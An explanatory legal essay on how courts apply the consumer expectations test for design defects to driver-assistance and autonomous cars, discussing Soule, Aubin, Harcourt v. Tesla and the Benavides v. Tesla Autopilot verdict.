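# Consumer expectations of driver-assistance and autonomous vehicles in design defect litigation

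## What is the consumer expectations test, and how does it apply to cars?

Product liability is the part of American tort law that lets an injured person recover money from the maker or seller of a defective product. It is mostly state law, so the meaning of "defective" can vary by state. Many states use the consumer expectations test, under which a product's design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Courts developed the test in cases about construction machines, buses and conventional cars, and they now have to apply it to cars that steer and brake on their own.

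The test matters most for design defect claims. A manufacturing defect is an error in making a single unit, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of thousands. Jurors can recognise it by comparing that unit with the maker's plans or with other units. A design defect is a flaw in the plans themselves, so every unit shares it and the same comparison won't reveal it. Jurors need another standard, and most of the argument in this area is about which one to use. Failure to warn is a separate claim that inadequate warnings or instructions made the product defective.

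### Where the test comes from

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) made sellers strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for products in a defective condition "unreasonably dangerous" to the user. A note to that section, comment i, defines "unreasonably dangerous" as more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common to the community, would expect.

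InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints the comment's examples, which are mostly things people consume. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is unreasonably dangerous, because no ordinary buyer expects that.

Under comment i, an injured person loses if the danger was obvious or the public already thought poorly of the product, because the product was as safe as people expected. The Supreme Court of California rejected this result in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when the load seemed to tip. He jumped out, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. The trial judge told the jurors that a design was defective only if the product was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use",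 and they found for the defendants by ten votes to two.

The court reversed and adopted two alternative tests for design defect in California. A design is defective if the plaintiff shows that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Even if the product meets those expectations, its design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

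The risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test, weighs risks against benefits. The Supreme Court of California listed factors including how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what new drawbacks it would have brought. The court thought consumer expectations were not enough on their own because, quoting the scholar John Wade, the consumer often "would have no idea how safe the product could be made".

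The American Law Institute later went much further in its *Restatement (Third)* on products liability. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Comment g adds that "consumer expectations do not constitute an independent standard" for judging designs. Expectations, including those that come from advertising and marketing, are still one factor in that judgment. *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article defending this choice, calls expectations "too amorphous" to stand alone.

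About half of states have also eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024).

### Why the choice of test matters

The choice decides who has to prove what, and which witnesses the jury hears.

| | Consumer expectations test (California) | Risk-benefit test (California) | Restatement (Third), section 2(b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
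| Plaintiff must prove | The product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, and this caused harm | The design caused harm | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and its absence made the product not reasonably safe |
| Maker must prove | Nothing on the design's merits | The design's benefits outweigh its risks | Nothing, though it will usually contest the alternative |
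| Safer alternative design | Not needed | One factor | Needed in most cases |
| Experts | May explain the accident and its cause, but generally not what consumers expect | May testify on risk, cost and feasibility | May testify on risk, cost and feasibility |

California shifted the burden of proof under the risk-benefit test to the manufacturer because it has the engineering records and the plaintiff does not. Even so, plaintiffs' lawyers there usually prefer the consumer expectations test. Peters (2013), a plaintiffs' lawyer, explains in *Products-liability jury instructions* that a risk-benefit trial takes longer, costs more and involves many more experts. In his view, it also tends to lead jurors to ask whether the manufacturer was careless, which strict liability is supposed to leave out.

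California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected "when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way", that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the unsafe performance was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The ordinary consumer is a hypothetical reasonable person, so a plaintiff who says "I did not expect to get hurt" has not shown what an ordinary consumer would have expected.

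### California's limit

Before the jury hears that instruction, the judge has to decide whether the test can apply. The Supreme Court of California set this requirement in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), a case about a car.

Terri Soule was driving a 1982 Camaro when a Datsun skidded into its path and struck it near the left front wheel. Estimates of the combined closing speed ranged from 30 to 70 miles per hour. The bracket holding the wheel assembly tore loose, the wheel collapsed rearward, and the floor under the pedals crumpled upward. Both her ankles broke. She blamed a weak weld and a frame design that did nothing to stop the wheel's travel once the bracket failed, while General Motors blamed the force of the crash. Experts on metallurgy, biomechanics and crash simulation disputed the cause at trial. The judge gave the consumer expectations instruction over GM's objection, and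 the jury awarded Soule $1.65 million.

The Supreme Court of California held that the instruction was a mistake. An ordinary consumer cannot expect a car's frame to stay intact in every accident, and everyday experience tells nobody how a wheel bracket ought to behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed. The test applies only where the product fell below the "commonly accepted minimum safety assumptions of its ordinary consumers". Where it did not, jurors must weigh risks and benefits. (Soule kept her award. Both sides had tried the case as a technical dispute, so the court thought it unlikely that the wrong instruction had changed the result.)

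GM had asked the court to abolish the test, arguing that it was vague and depended on what uninformed people think. The justices declined and gave examples of failures that jurors can judge without an engineer's help. Consumers expect that a car will not explode while idling at a stoplight, lose its steering or brakes as it leaves the dealership, or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. If a plaintiff proves that the design caused such a failure, the jury can find the design defective on that basis, and the maker may not defend it with expert evidence that it was a good compromise.

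The same logic limits the plaintiff's use of experts, because jurors do not need a witness to tell them what they expect if a product's minimum safety is common knowledge. The court left room for an exception where a product has a small, specialised group of users whose expectations lay jurors would not share.

Under *Soule*, the consumer expectations test can apply to complicated products. If a new car's brakes fail, anyone can judge that failure, even though the car and the cause of the failure are complicated.

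### Florida's rule, and an airbag

Florida's leading case, the state Supreme Court's decision in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), sets no such threshold. William Aubin developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after working in the early 1970s around joint compounds and ceiling sprays that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. An appeals court threw out his judgment of more than $6.6 million, partly because the trial judge had applied the *Restatement (Second)*, with its consumer expectations test, instead of the *Restatement (Third)*. The Supreme Court rejected that view and reinstated the judgment.

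The court's reasons apply to any new technology. A manufacturer does much to create its product's image, and so shapes what people expect of it. The court thought a test should take that into account. It also quoted Pennsylvania's high court, which said the newer Restatement's requirement of an alternative design could exempt novel products from liability when no alternative exists.

The Supreme Court of Florida still allowed risk-utility evidence. A plaintiff may offer a safer design but does not have to, and the maker may argue that no safer design existed or that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. The state's standard jury instructions had given both tests as alternative definitions of a defective design for over two decades, and the court left those instructions in place.

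Suppose a driver hits an oncoming car head-on at speed, and her airbag never opens. In California, the judge first asks whether ordinary consumers have minimum safety expectations about airbags in a crash like this one. Precedent favours her, because in *McCabe v. American Honda* (2002), which Peters quotes, the Court of Appeal held that jurors could infer a violation of those expectations from an airbag's failure to open in a high-speed, head-on collision. If the judge gives the consumer expectations instruction, she describes the crash and the car, and the jurors rely on their own sense of what an airbag is for. The manufacturer's engineers could dispute what caused her injuries, but they could not defeat this theory by testifying that the crash sensor struck a reasonable balance.

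Which test applies can depend on the crash. The California Court of Appeal's *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp.* (1999) involved a claim that an airbag had opened in a low-speed collision and injured the driver. The court approved instructing the jury on the risk-benefit test alone, reasoning that airbag deployment is, "quite fortunately", outside everyday experience. Four years earlier, another panel had allowed the consumer expectations test on a similar complaint. The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), a case about a toddler who set a parked car moving, cites the two decisions together, and they are hard to reconcile.

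Under *Aubin*, the driver in the head-on crash would not have to meet California's threshold for using the consumer expectations test. Her jury would ordinarily hear both definitions of a design defect and could find a defect under either. She could show that a better sensor was available, and the maker could respond with its own evidence about trade-offs. The engineers' testimony would partly offset the advantage of easier access to the test.

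However, Faegre Drinker (2020), a law firm, reports that a Florida appeal court allowed a trial judge to give only the risk-utility instruction in a case about a complex medical device. A carmaker could try the same argument about airbag software, though a head-on crash looks like a poor case for it.

States differ on when the test applies. California courts have refused to apply it to a car roof that failed in a rollover, but Nevada's Supreme Court allowed it for the same kind of accident in *Ford Motor Company v. Trejo* (2017), reprinted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. Ford argued that no buyer has expectations about a roof's strength-to-weight ratio. The majority considered this irrelevant because jurors could decide whether the roof protected people less than a reasonable consumer would expect, and it upheld a $4.5 million verdict. The dissent objected that jurors had heard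 days of evidence about alternative roofs but received no instruction on how to use it.

### Cars that share the driving

All of these cases involve a human driver and a machine that fails. Automation changes who is supposed to be doing what.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 driver assistance both steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise at all times and be ready to act. A car at Level 3 or above is an autonomous vehicle, which means the system does all the driving in at least some conditions without human supervision. A Level 3 system can still prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 car can reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, and a Level 5 car would work anywhere a person could drive.

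The operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions for which the maker designed the system. It might include divided highways in dry weather but not city streets. A maker can enforce the limit with software that keeps the system from switching on elsewhere, or it can state the limit in the manual and rely on the driver to follow it. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 package of adaptive cruise control and lane centering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), the manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers engage it on two-lane county roads.

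Driver monitoring checks that the driver is paying attention. Some systems sense hands on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's face or eyes. If the driver stops responding, the car can sound a warning and then disable the driver-assistance feature.

Suppose a Level 2 car is heading for a parked truck while its driver looks down at a phone, and neither the driver nor the car brakes. Whether the car performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect depends on what it was supposed to do. A consumer might expect any system that controls speed to stop for a large object straight ahead. A consumer who understood the manual might expect the system only to help, with the driver responsible for noticing the truck. Someone could also reasonably expect a car that depends on an attentive driver to detect when the driver is not paying attention. The driver in *Benavides*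 held the first two views at once, testifying that watching for stop signs was his job but also that he thought the car would stop for a parked car.

*Soule*'s examples do not settle this. A driver whose brakes fail outside the dealership has done his part by pressing the pedal, but in the Level 2 crash the driver also failed to do his. That does not automatically defeat the claim, because the California instruction covers foreseeable misuse, and looking at a phone is highly foreseeable. The driver's lapse may still reduce what he recovers. A pedestrian is in a different position because she never agreed to supervise the car, and the Judicial Council of California notes that a product's "users" include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable.

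With an autonomous vehicle, the division of labour between human and system is clearer while the system is driving in the conditions it was designed for. Jurors must then decide how well an ordinary person expects a computer to drive, a question that did not arise in earlier car cases.

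## Can ordinary consumers form reliable expectations of an automated car's safety?

In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), law professor Bryant Walker Smith predicted that consumers would compare an automated car with a human driver, usually themselves. Mark Geistfeld, also a law professor, argued the same year that courts should look at how safely a whole fleet drives, regardless of what happened in the particular crash. These approaches conflict when a car that is safer than people on average makes a mistake that a person would not.

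### Comparing the car with a human driver

Smith expects many injury claims to depend on whether the automated system drove unreasonably. A plaintiff could argue either that a human driver would have done better in the same circumstances or that a comparable automated system would have. He thinks the human comparison fits the consumer expectations test most naturally, because a consumer probably expects the system to perform "at least as well as she would in any given situation".

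He offers this as common sense and cites no survey. It is plausible, but it sets a higher standard than the average human driver meets, because someone who pictures her own driving probably pictures herself sober and awake. By his figures, 31% of US road deaths in 2014 involved alcohol, and a driver at the legal limit is nearly four times as likely to crash as a sober one.

The human comparison can also help the maker. In February 2016 one of Google's research cars was merging back into a lane and predicted that an approaching bus would let it in. The test driver predicted the same and did not intervene, but the bus kept coming. A plaintiff would find it hard to argue that the car did worse than a person, because a trained person made the same mistake. But Google then changed the software so that its cars would be less likely to predict that a bus would yield, and a plaintiff could cite the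 newer version as the better system.

Expectations may rise as the technology improves. Smith imagines a driver who runs a stop sign at a rural junction and hits a second car. If a careful person was driving the second car, she would probably not be liable. But if the second car was driving itself, its injured passengers might argue that it should have detected that the first car wasn't slowing down and moved out of the way. Jurors might expect this of a computer even if they wouldn't expect it of a person.

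Familiarity does not make expectations accurate, though. Smith warns that a driver who learns that automatic braking prevents many crashes may come to rely on it too much, and his figures help explain why. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and have about six million police-reported crashes, or one for every 500,000 miles. The average car covers 11,300 miles a year, so even if every crash involved two cars, it would be in one only about every 22 years. A system twice as dangerous as a human driver could easily run for a decade without a crash, giving its owner no reason to worry.

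### Judging the whole fleet

Smith and Geistfeld both note that a single operating system drives every car in a fleet, but Geistfeld bases a liability rule on this fact. He argues that because one system does all the driving, its performance across the fleet is the right measure of its safety.

He first considers whether anything malfunctioned. If a sensor broke or a programmer made an error, the maker is strictly liable. The consumer expectations test suits such cases well because people expect a product to work as its maker intended, even if the fleet has a good safety record.

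If the system was working as designed, the maker has met its duty to design it reasonably safely if testing before sale shows that the fleet drives at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles. Smith reports that the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had informally suggested the same figure at the time.

The maker must also tell buyers about the remaining crash risk, and Geistfeld proposes doing this through the price of insurance. Insurers would use the fleet data to set an annual premium, which the maker would disclose to buyers. If a conventional car costs $1,000 a year to insure and the autonomous one costs $500, a buyer can compare those prices without knowing anything about sensors or software.

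| Cause of the crash | Maker's liability under Geistfeld's approach |
| --- | --- |
| Broken hardware or a programming error | Strict liability |
| Hacking by an outsider | Strict liability, with a caveat |
| A fully functioning system, with adequate test data and disclosure of the premium | None for the crash itself |
| Unsafe design or poor warnings about how to deploy the vehicle | Ordinary product liability |
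| A design that treats bystanders worse than buyers | Ordinary negligence |

The approach covers only autonomous vehicles. Geistfeld thinks driver assistance raises no fundamentally new liability problem because a human is still behind the wheel, and Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, agrees. Geistfeld also wants NHTSA to turn the testing and disclosure duties into federal regulations. A maker that complied would satisfy its tort duties in most states, and federal law would override the corresponding claims in the rest. Pankey supports this plan but found in 2023 that NHTSA's rules still fell far short of it. Geistfeld defended his performance-based approach in an interview on *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a podcast episode from the law firm Tucker Ellis.

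Under this scheme, buyers need only understand a price instead of predicting what the car will do in traffic. But the price measures danger imperfectly, because premiums reflect what insurers expect to pay. Smith notes that most states require only $25,000 of liability coverage per death, while the average death costs society about $9 million. He adds that automated cars may be more expensive to repair. A premium could therefore rise even as deaths fell.

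It is also hard to tell a malfunctioning system from a working one. In Google's bus crash, the software made a wrong prediction, and Google's account mentions no broken part. If a wrong prediction counts as a programming error, the maker is strictly liable for most of the crashes its system causes, and the fleet data rarely matters. If it doesn't, a car could hit something in plain view and still count as "fully functioning".

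Geistfeld accepts that states that don't follow the majority approach to tort law might reach different results. California and Florida are obvious candidates because they use consumer expectations tests.

### One crash in a safer fleet

Suppose an autonomous fleet has 100 police-reported crashes over 100 million miles, while human drivers would have about 200 over that distance at the national rate. In one of the fleet's crashes, on a clear afternoon, a car drives itself at 30 miles per hour into a stationary van that any attentive human would have stopped for, injuring the car's passenger.

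If the passenger's expectation concerns the fleet's crash rate, the car met it, because the fleet crashes half as often as human drivers do, as she expected. The fleet barely reaches Geistfeld's threshold, so if the maker had the test data before sale and disclosed the premium, she loses unless something malfunctioned.

If the expectation concerns the single manoeuvre, the car failed to meet it, and the 100 avoided crashes are no defence. Smith takes a similar view of the risk-utility test when a plaintiff compares the car with another automated system. The jury would ask whether a reasonable change could have prevented this injury, and the many injuries the system prevented elsewhere would "generally be irrelevant".

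Courts already judge human drivers on each manoeuvre. A driver who hits a parked van because she was looking at her phone is negligent, even if she has had a clean record for 30 years. Some safety specialists want a similar rule for computers. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving by the computer among their safety criteria. In a slide presentation, Koopman (2024) asks whether safety means matching the statistics of human drivers, who are sometimes drunk, and answers that "it takes a lot more".

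The case for the fleet rate is stronger when fixing one mistake causes others. Suppose engineers could have prevented the van crash by making the car brake more readily, but the extra braking would have caused three rear-end collisions. The fleet would then have had 102 crashes instead of 100. A jury that looked only at the van crash would penalise the safer design. The maker could use this trade-off to defend the design in Florida, but not in California if the crash violated minimum safety expectations.

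Some fixes have no such drawback. Smith points out that an alternative design that changes only a few lines of code may cost almost nothing. If the engineers could have prevented the van crash without causing any others, the fleet's good record does little to justify leaving the fault in.

### Can jurors judge a visible mistake?

Most jurors have driven, and all have been around cars. They know, without understanding neural networks, that a competent driver does not run into a large stationary object in daylight. *Soule*'s example of failed brakes is similar, because consumers can expect brakes to work without knowing how they are engineered.

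Fairness also supports this argument. A pedestrian hit by a human driver can bring a simple negligence claim. If software makes the same mistake, she should not need a team of engineers to recover for the same injury. In the verdicts Smith collected, defendants won 53% of product liability cases involving motor vehicles, compared with 35% of negligence cases. When plaintiffs won, the median award was $2 million in product liability cases and $30,000 in negligence cases. Smith suggests that the cost of proving a defect may discourage people with smaller injuries from bringing product liability claims, and that the consumer expectations test could make a defect easier to prove.

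Manufacturers can reply that knowing how people drive does not tell jurors how a computer should drive. Software may miss an object that a person would see and detect one that a person would miss. Its designers also have to decide how much evidence of an obstacle justifies braking hard, and everyday experience does not show where to set that threshold.

The reply is persuasive for some crashes. Google's car had to predict what a bus driver would do, and reasonable people could disagree about the right prediction. The reply is weaker for the stationary van, since *Soule* allows the consumer expectations test for complicated products. The risk of extra rear-end collisions is a good policy reason to prefer the risk-benefit test, but it does not show that jurors have no expectations.

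In May 2016 a tractor-trailer turned across the path of Joshua Brown's Tesla, which was running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The car did not detect the trailer, and Brown died in the crash. According to Pankey, the trailer would have been visible for at least seven seconds, and Brown had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip. Pankey treats this as ordinary driver negligence. Smith sees potential liability for Tesla and its supplier as well, because the car's systems might have prevented the crash. Smith's view is more convincing, since a careless driver and a defective design can both contribute to the same crash.

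### A toddler in a Tesla

*Harcourt v. Tesla* (2026) shows that a plaintiff can lose under the consumer expectations test even when almost everyone would share her surprise. The case did not involve driving automation.

In December 2018 Mallory Harcourt, eight and a half months pregnant, bought a Tesla Model X. Four days later she parked it in her driveway and went to change her son's nappy in the garage, leaving two car doors open and the key fob in the car. The boy, aged two and a half, climbed in. The car had no start button, and with the fob inside, a driver only had to press the brake and move a stalk to put it in gear. The boy did both and then pressed the accelerator. Harcourt turned towards the car, hoping it would "see her" and stop. It hit her at six or seven miles per hour and pinned her against a wall, breaking her leg and pelvis. Her daughter, born about a week later, was unhurt.

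Harcourt's original lawsuit included claims for negligence and misrepresentation. By trial, she relied only on the consumer expectations test and had expressly given up the risk-benefit test. The judge asked which feature of the car was less safe than people would expect. Her side answered that the missing start button was a risk-benefit point, and that consumers expect a two-year-old to be unable to start and drive a car. The judge ended the case before it reached the jury, but remarked that Harcourt "may be right" that the car was defective.

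The California Court of Appeal affirmed. It said the state's Supreme Court had identified two situations in which consumers form minimum safety assumptions. One involves a common safety device in a common situation, such as the missing grab bar on a city bus in a 1982 case. The other is an extreme failure like *Soule*'s examples. Lower courts have gone somewhat further, but Harcourt's case did not resemble those cases either. A toddler completing several steps to move a car was an unusual misuse, and Harcourt had not shown that people think of a start button as a safety device. She also agreed that the Model X was "not a normal car", so assumptions about normal cars might not apply to it.

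The court accepted that consumers may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to drive a car. That expectation was not enough for the test to apply, because almost every injury from a product is unexpected. If surprise were enough, the test would always apply and every product that injured a consumer would have a design defect.

The passenger in the van crash would therefore lose if she said only that she had not expected to be hurt. She would have to identify an assumption that ordinary people share, for example that a car driving itself in daylight will stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane. Her case would be stronger than Harcourt's, because she was using the car exactly as its maker intended and the situation is common. She could also argue that the crash was an extreme failure, although the maker would reply that nothing had malfunctioned.

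The "not a normal car" remark is more useful to manufacturers, since an autonomous vehicle is even less normal than a Model X. But the court also relied heavily on the unusual misuse, so reading the remark to bar the consumer expectations test for any new technology goes too far. The trial judge had gone further, reasoning that the test did not cover the failure of the car's complicated safety system as a whole. The appeal court did not repeat that reasoning, which would exclude nearly every claim about driving software from the test.

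In driver-assistance cases, carmakers could argue that an inattentive driver was misusing the car, as the toddler did. But inattention is far more common than a toddler at the controls, so people are more likely to have expectations about it. A plaintiff is safest pleading both tests. The California Court of Appeal called Harcourt's decision to rely on only one "somewhat surprising".

### Victims who bought nothing

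According to Smith, pedestrians and cyclists account for more than 15% of the people killed in US crashes. They did not choose the car, read its manual or see an insurance premium. They can still rely on the consumer expectations test in California, where foreseeable victims count as users. The people the car struck in *Benavides* were also bystanders.

A bystander can base her expectations only on ordinary experience of traffic. She may not know whether a person or a computer is driving. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. Pankey recounts that Uber's system could not brake in an emergency solely to make a crash less severe, so the car depended on a safety driver, who was allegedly streaming a television show. A pedestrian could not have known about that arrangement. For bystanders, it is therefore more natural to compare the car with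 a human driver than with a fleet statistic.

Fleet averages can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose conventional cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, 85 inside vehicles and 15 outside, while an autonomous fleet causes 50 over the same distance, 30 inside and 20 outside. Total deaths fall by half, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise by a third. Koopman lists avoiding risk transfer as a requirement separate from reducing overall risk.

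Geistfeld argues that a manufacturer must treat buyers and bystanders equally when it designs the vehicle and its operating system, or face an ordinary negligence claim. Such a claim would cover software that deliberately endangered pedestrians to protect passengers. It is less clear that it would cover the fleet above if the extra deaths occurred because the sensors detect cars better than they detect people. A separate safety threshold for bystanders would address the problem more directly.

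### Can fleet data give consumers an anchor?

In 2017 Smith called it premature to say that driverless cars were already safer than conventional ones, because no company had driven the hundreds of millions of miles that a statistical comparison might need. Road deaths are rare, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 5% chance of driving 260 million miles without a death. Injuries are more than 100 times as common, so comparing injury rates takes far less driving.

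The lack of mileage is temporary. By 2023, as Pankey notes, Waymo was carrying passengers in fully autonomous cars in San Francisco and the Phoenix area. People who ride in such cars, or cross the street in front of them, can start to form expectations from experience, such as whether the cars usually stop at crossings. But they don't see rare failures often enough to estimate how likely they are.

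Published crash data can fill that gap if automated cars are compared fairly with human drivers. A fleet that avoids snow and motorways should not get credit for crashing less often than people who drive in both. The human benchmark also matters, since a fleet could be safer than the average driver but not safer than a sober, attentive one. Last year's crash rate may also be out of date if the cars' software has since been updated.

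Even good crash data is hard to use under the consumer expectations test, because *Soule* bases minimum expectations on everyday experience, and most people do not learn crash rates that way. If jurors need a statistician to explain what they should expect, a California judge has a good reason to instruct them on the risk-benefit test instead, where the fleet's record is clearly relevant.

People may also care about individual mistakes even when the average safety record is good. Koopman recounts that in August 2023, after an injury crash involving a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its active fleet. The department may have had many reasons, but a low crash rate would not have shown whether Cruise's cars could deal with fire trucks.

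## What part did expectations play in Benavides v. Tesla?

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car running on Autopilot killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Both sides argued about what people expect of such a car, but it is not clear that the jury based its verdict on those expectations.

### The crash

On April 25, 2019, after dark, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control limits the car to 45 mph on roads like this. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the T-junction where the road ended and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Dillon Angulo and Naibel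 Benavides Leon, aged 22, killing Benavides Leon.

Most of these facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims and experts the jury could hear. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 66 seconds before the impact, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The parties disputed whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the automatic emergency brakes.

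McGee told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

McGee had a history of inattention. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch off Autopilot's steering for the rest of a drive when the driver ignores its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash he already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have given him a second.

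### What McGee believed, and what others might

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that stopping at stop signs was his job. He also testified that he thought the car would "avoid crashes" and stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, because someone can accept responsibility for a task and still expect help if he fails at it. McGee called Autopilot a "copilot", and Bloom thought a juror could take him at his word. On that view, McGee was responsible for driving but trusted Autopilot to step in.

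The ordinary consumer is hypothetical, so McGee's own beliefs do not settle what an ordinary consumer would expect. His acceptance of responsibility does not show that most people would expect the car to drive into a parked vehicle without a warning, and most people might not share his confidence in the brakes. He had never read the manual, and his 23 strikeouts suggest he was more careless than most owners.

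The other evidence about consumers was thin. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number, but it is only 7%. That result also does not show how many drivers expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle, which is closer to what McGee believed. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' two main experts, conceded that she had no study showing that the word "Autopilot" confused users.

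Public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, relate more directly to braking. In September 2016 he said that the car's radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking. He added that when Autopilot was steering, the car would most likely come to a complete stop, no matter what the object was. The next month he said that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he predicted that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make the car less safe. Tesla had also stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

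McGee expected almost exactly what Musk had described in 2016, but there was no evidence that he had heard any of these statements or seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy. He had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas hands-free. Under a test based on the ordinary consumer, what the public heard should matter more than what McGee heard, but a court would still want some evidence that the public had paid attention to the statements.

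### What the judge allowed the jury to decide

Tesla asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. A judge must read the evidence in the plaintiff's favour at that stage, so Judge Bloom's order decided only which questions could go to a jury.

The plaintiffs alleged three main design defects:

- Drivers could use Autopilot outside its operational design domain, on roads like Card Sound Road.
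- The driver monitoring was too weak to keep drivers attentive.
- The cruise control was defective. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, thought Autopilot should have braked or warned McGee about the obstacles it had detected.

Tesla replied that Autopilot met the industry standards of 2019, which left the driver to decide where to use it. It also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, had agreed that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

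Bloom set out both of Florida's tests for design defect, in line with *Aubin*, but let the claim proceed without applying either test separately. She relied on expert evidence that Autopilot's design led drivers "to become complacent and over rely" on it. Letting them use it on unsuitable roads made this more likely. On causation, she cited McGee's testimony that he expected the car to avoid the collision as a reason he might not be its sole cause.

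WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from a defence law firm, presents this part of the ruling as an application of Florida's two design-defect tests. That gives the consumer expectations test more weight than it had in the ruling. Over-reliance is relevant to both tests, because it can show that people expected more than the car delivered, or it can be a risk that a better design would have reduced. Bloom did not say which she meant, and she did not need to if the evidence was enough under either test.

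Bloom came closer to considering the ordinary consumer's perspective when she discussed the failure-to-warn claim. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Given Tesla's public claims, she found it at least debatable whether "the average consumer" would see that danger. She added that McGee's own knowledge of those claims did not matter to this question.

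The warnings were also open to dispute. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention and hold the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom regarded them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned both. McGee's failure to read it would normally have defeated a claim about its contents, but the plaintiffs had evidence that the electronic manual was hard to access.

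Bloom dismissed two claims. One, for a manufacturing defect, failed because nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, an idea close to Geistfeld's strict liability for programming errors, but she called the argument "specious".

The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had. This makes the design claim more important to bystanders. A pedestrian who never saw an advertisement cannot sue over it directly, but she can argue that the advertising raised ordinary consumers' expectations and that the car did not meet them.

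### The verdict

McGee was not a defendant at the trial. According to the news report *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, he had already settled a lawsuit over the death. The jury could still assign him fault, and it assigned 67% to him and 33% to Tesla.

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
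| Tesla's total | $242.57 million |

Some reports put the verdict at $329 million, a figure that includes McGee's share.

It is unclear which design-defect test the jury used. The trial covered only strict liability, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla on appeal. That could include both the design claim and the warning claim. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *In Re* decision on civil jury instructions, a note to the standard instruction for design claims refers judges to *Aubin* to decide which test to give. The jury therefore probably heard both tests. If so, a finding of defective design would be consistent with either, and the division of fault would not show which one the jurors used.

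In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that it should get a new trial if any one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence. If an appeal court accepted this argument, it could order a new trial over weak evidence on consumer expectations, even if the plaintiffs had a strong case on risk and utility.

### Do consumers expect features or results?

In its motion, Tesla took the alleged defects one at a time and asked whether an ordinary consumer in 2019 would have expected the missing feature. More than 70 models offered driver assistance, but only one, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing, software that limits a system to certain locations. Only four cars monitored the driver with a camera. No car's emergency braking reacted to anything except the rear of a vehicle in its own lane. Tesla concluded that ordinary consumers would not have expected its car to do what no other car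 of the time could do.

Before trial, the plaintiffs had argued instead that the defects themselves "created the consumer expectation" that Autopilot would protect people from the consequences of careless driving.

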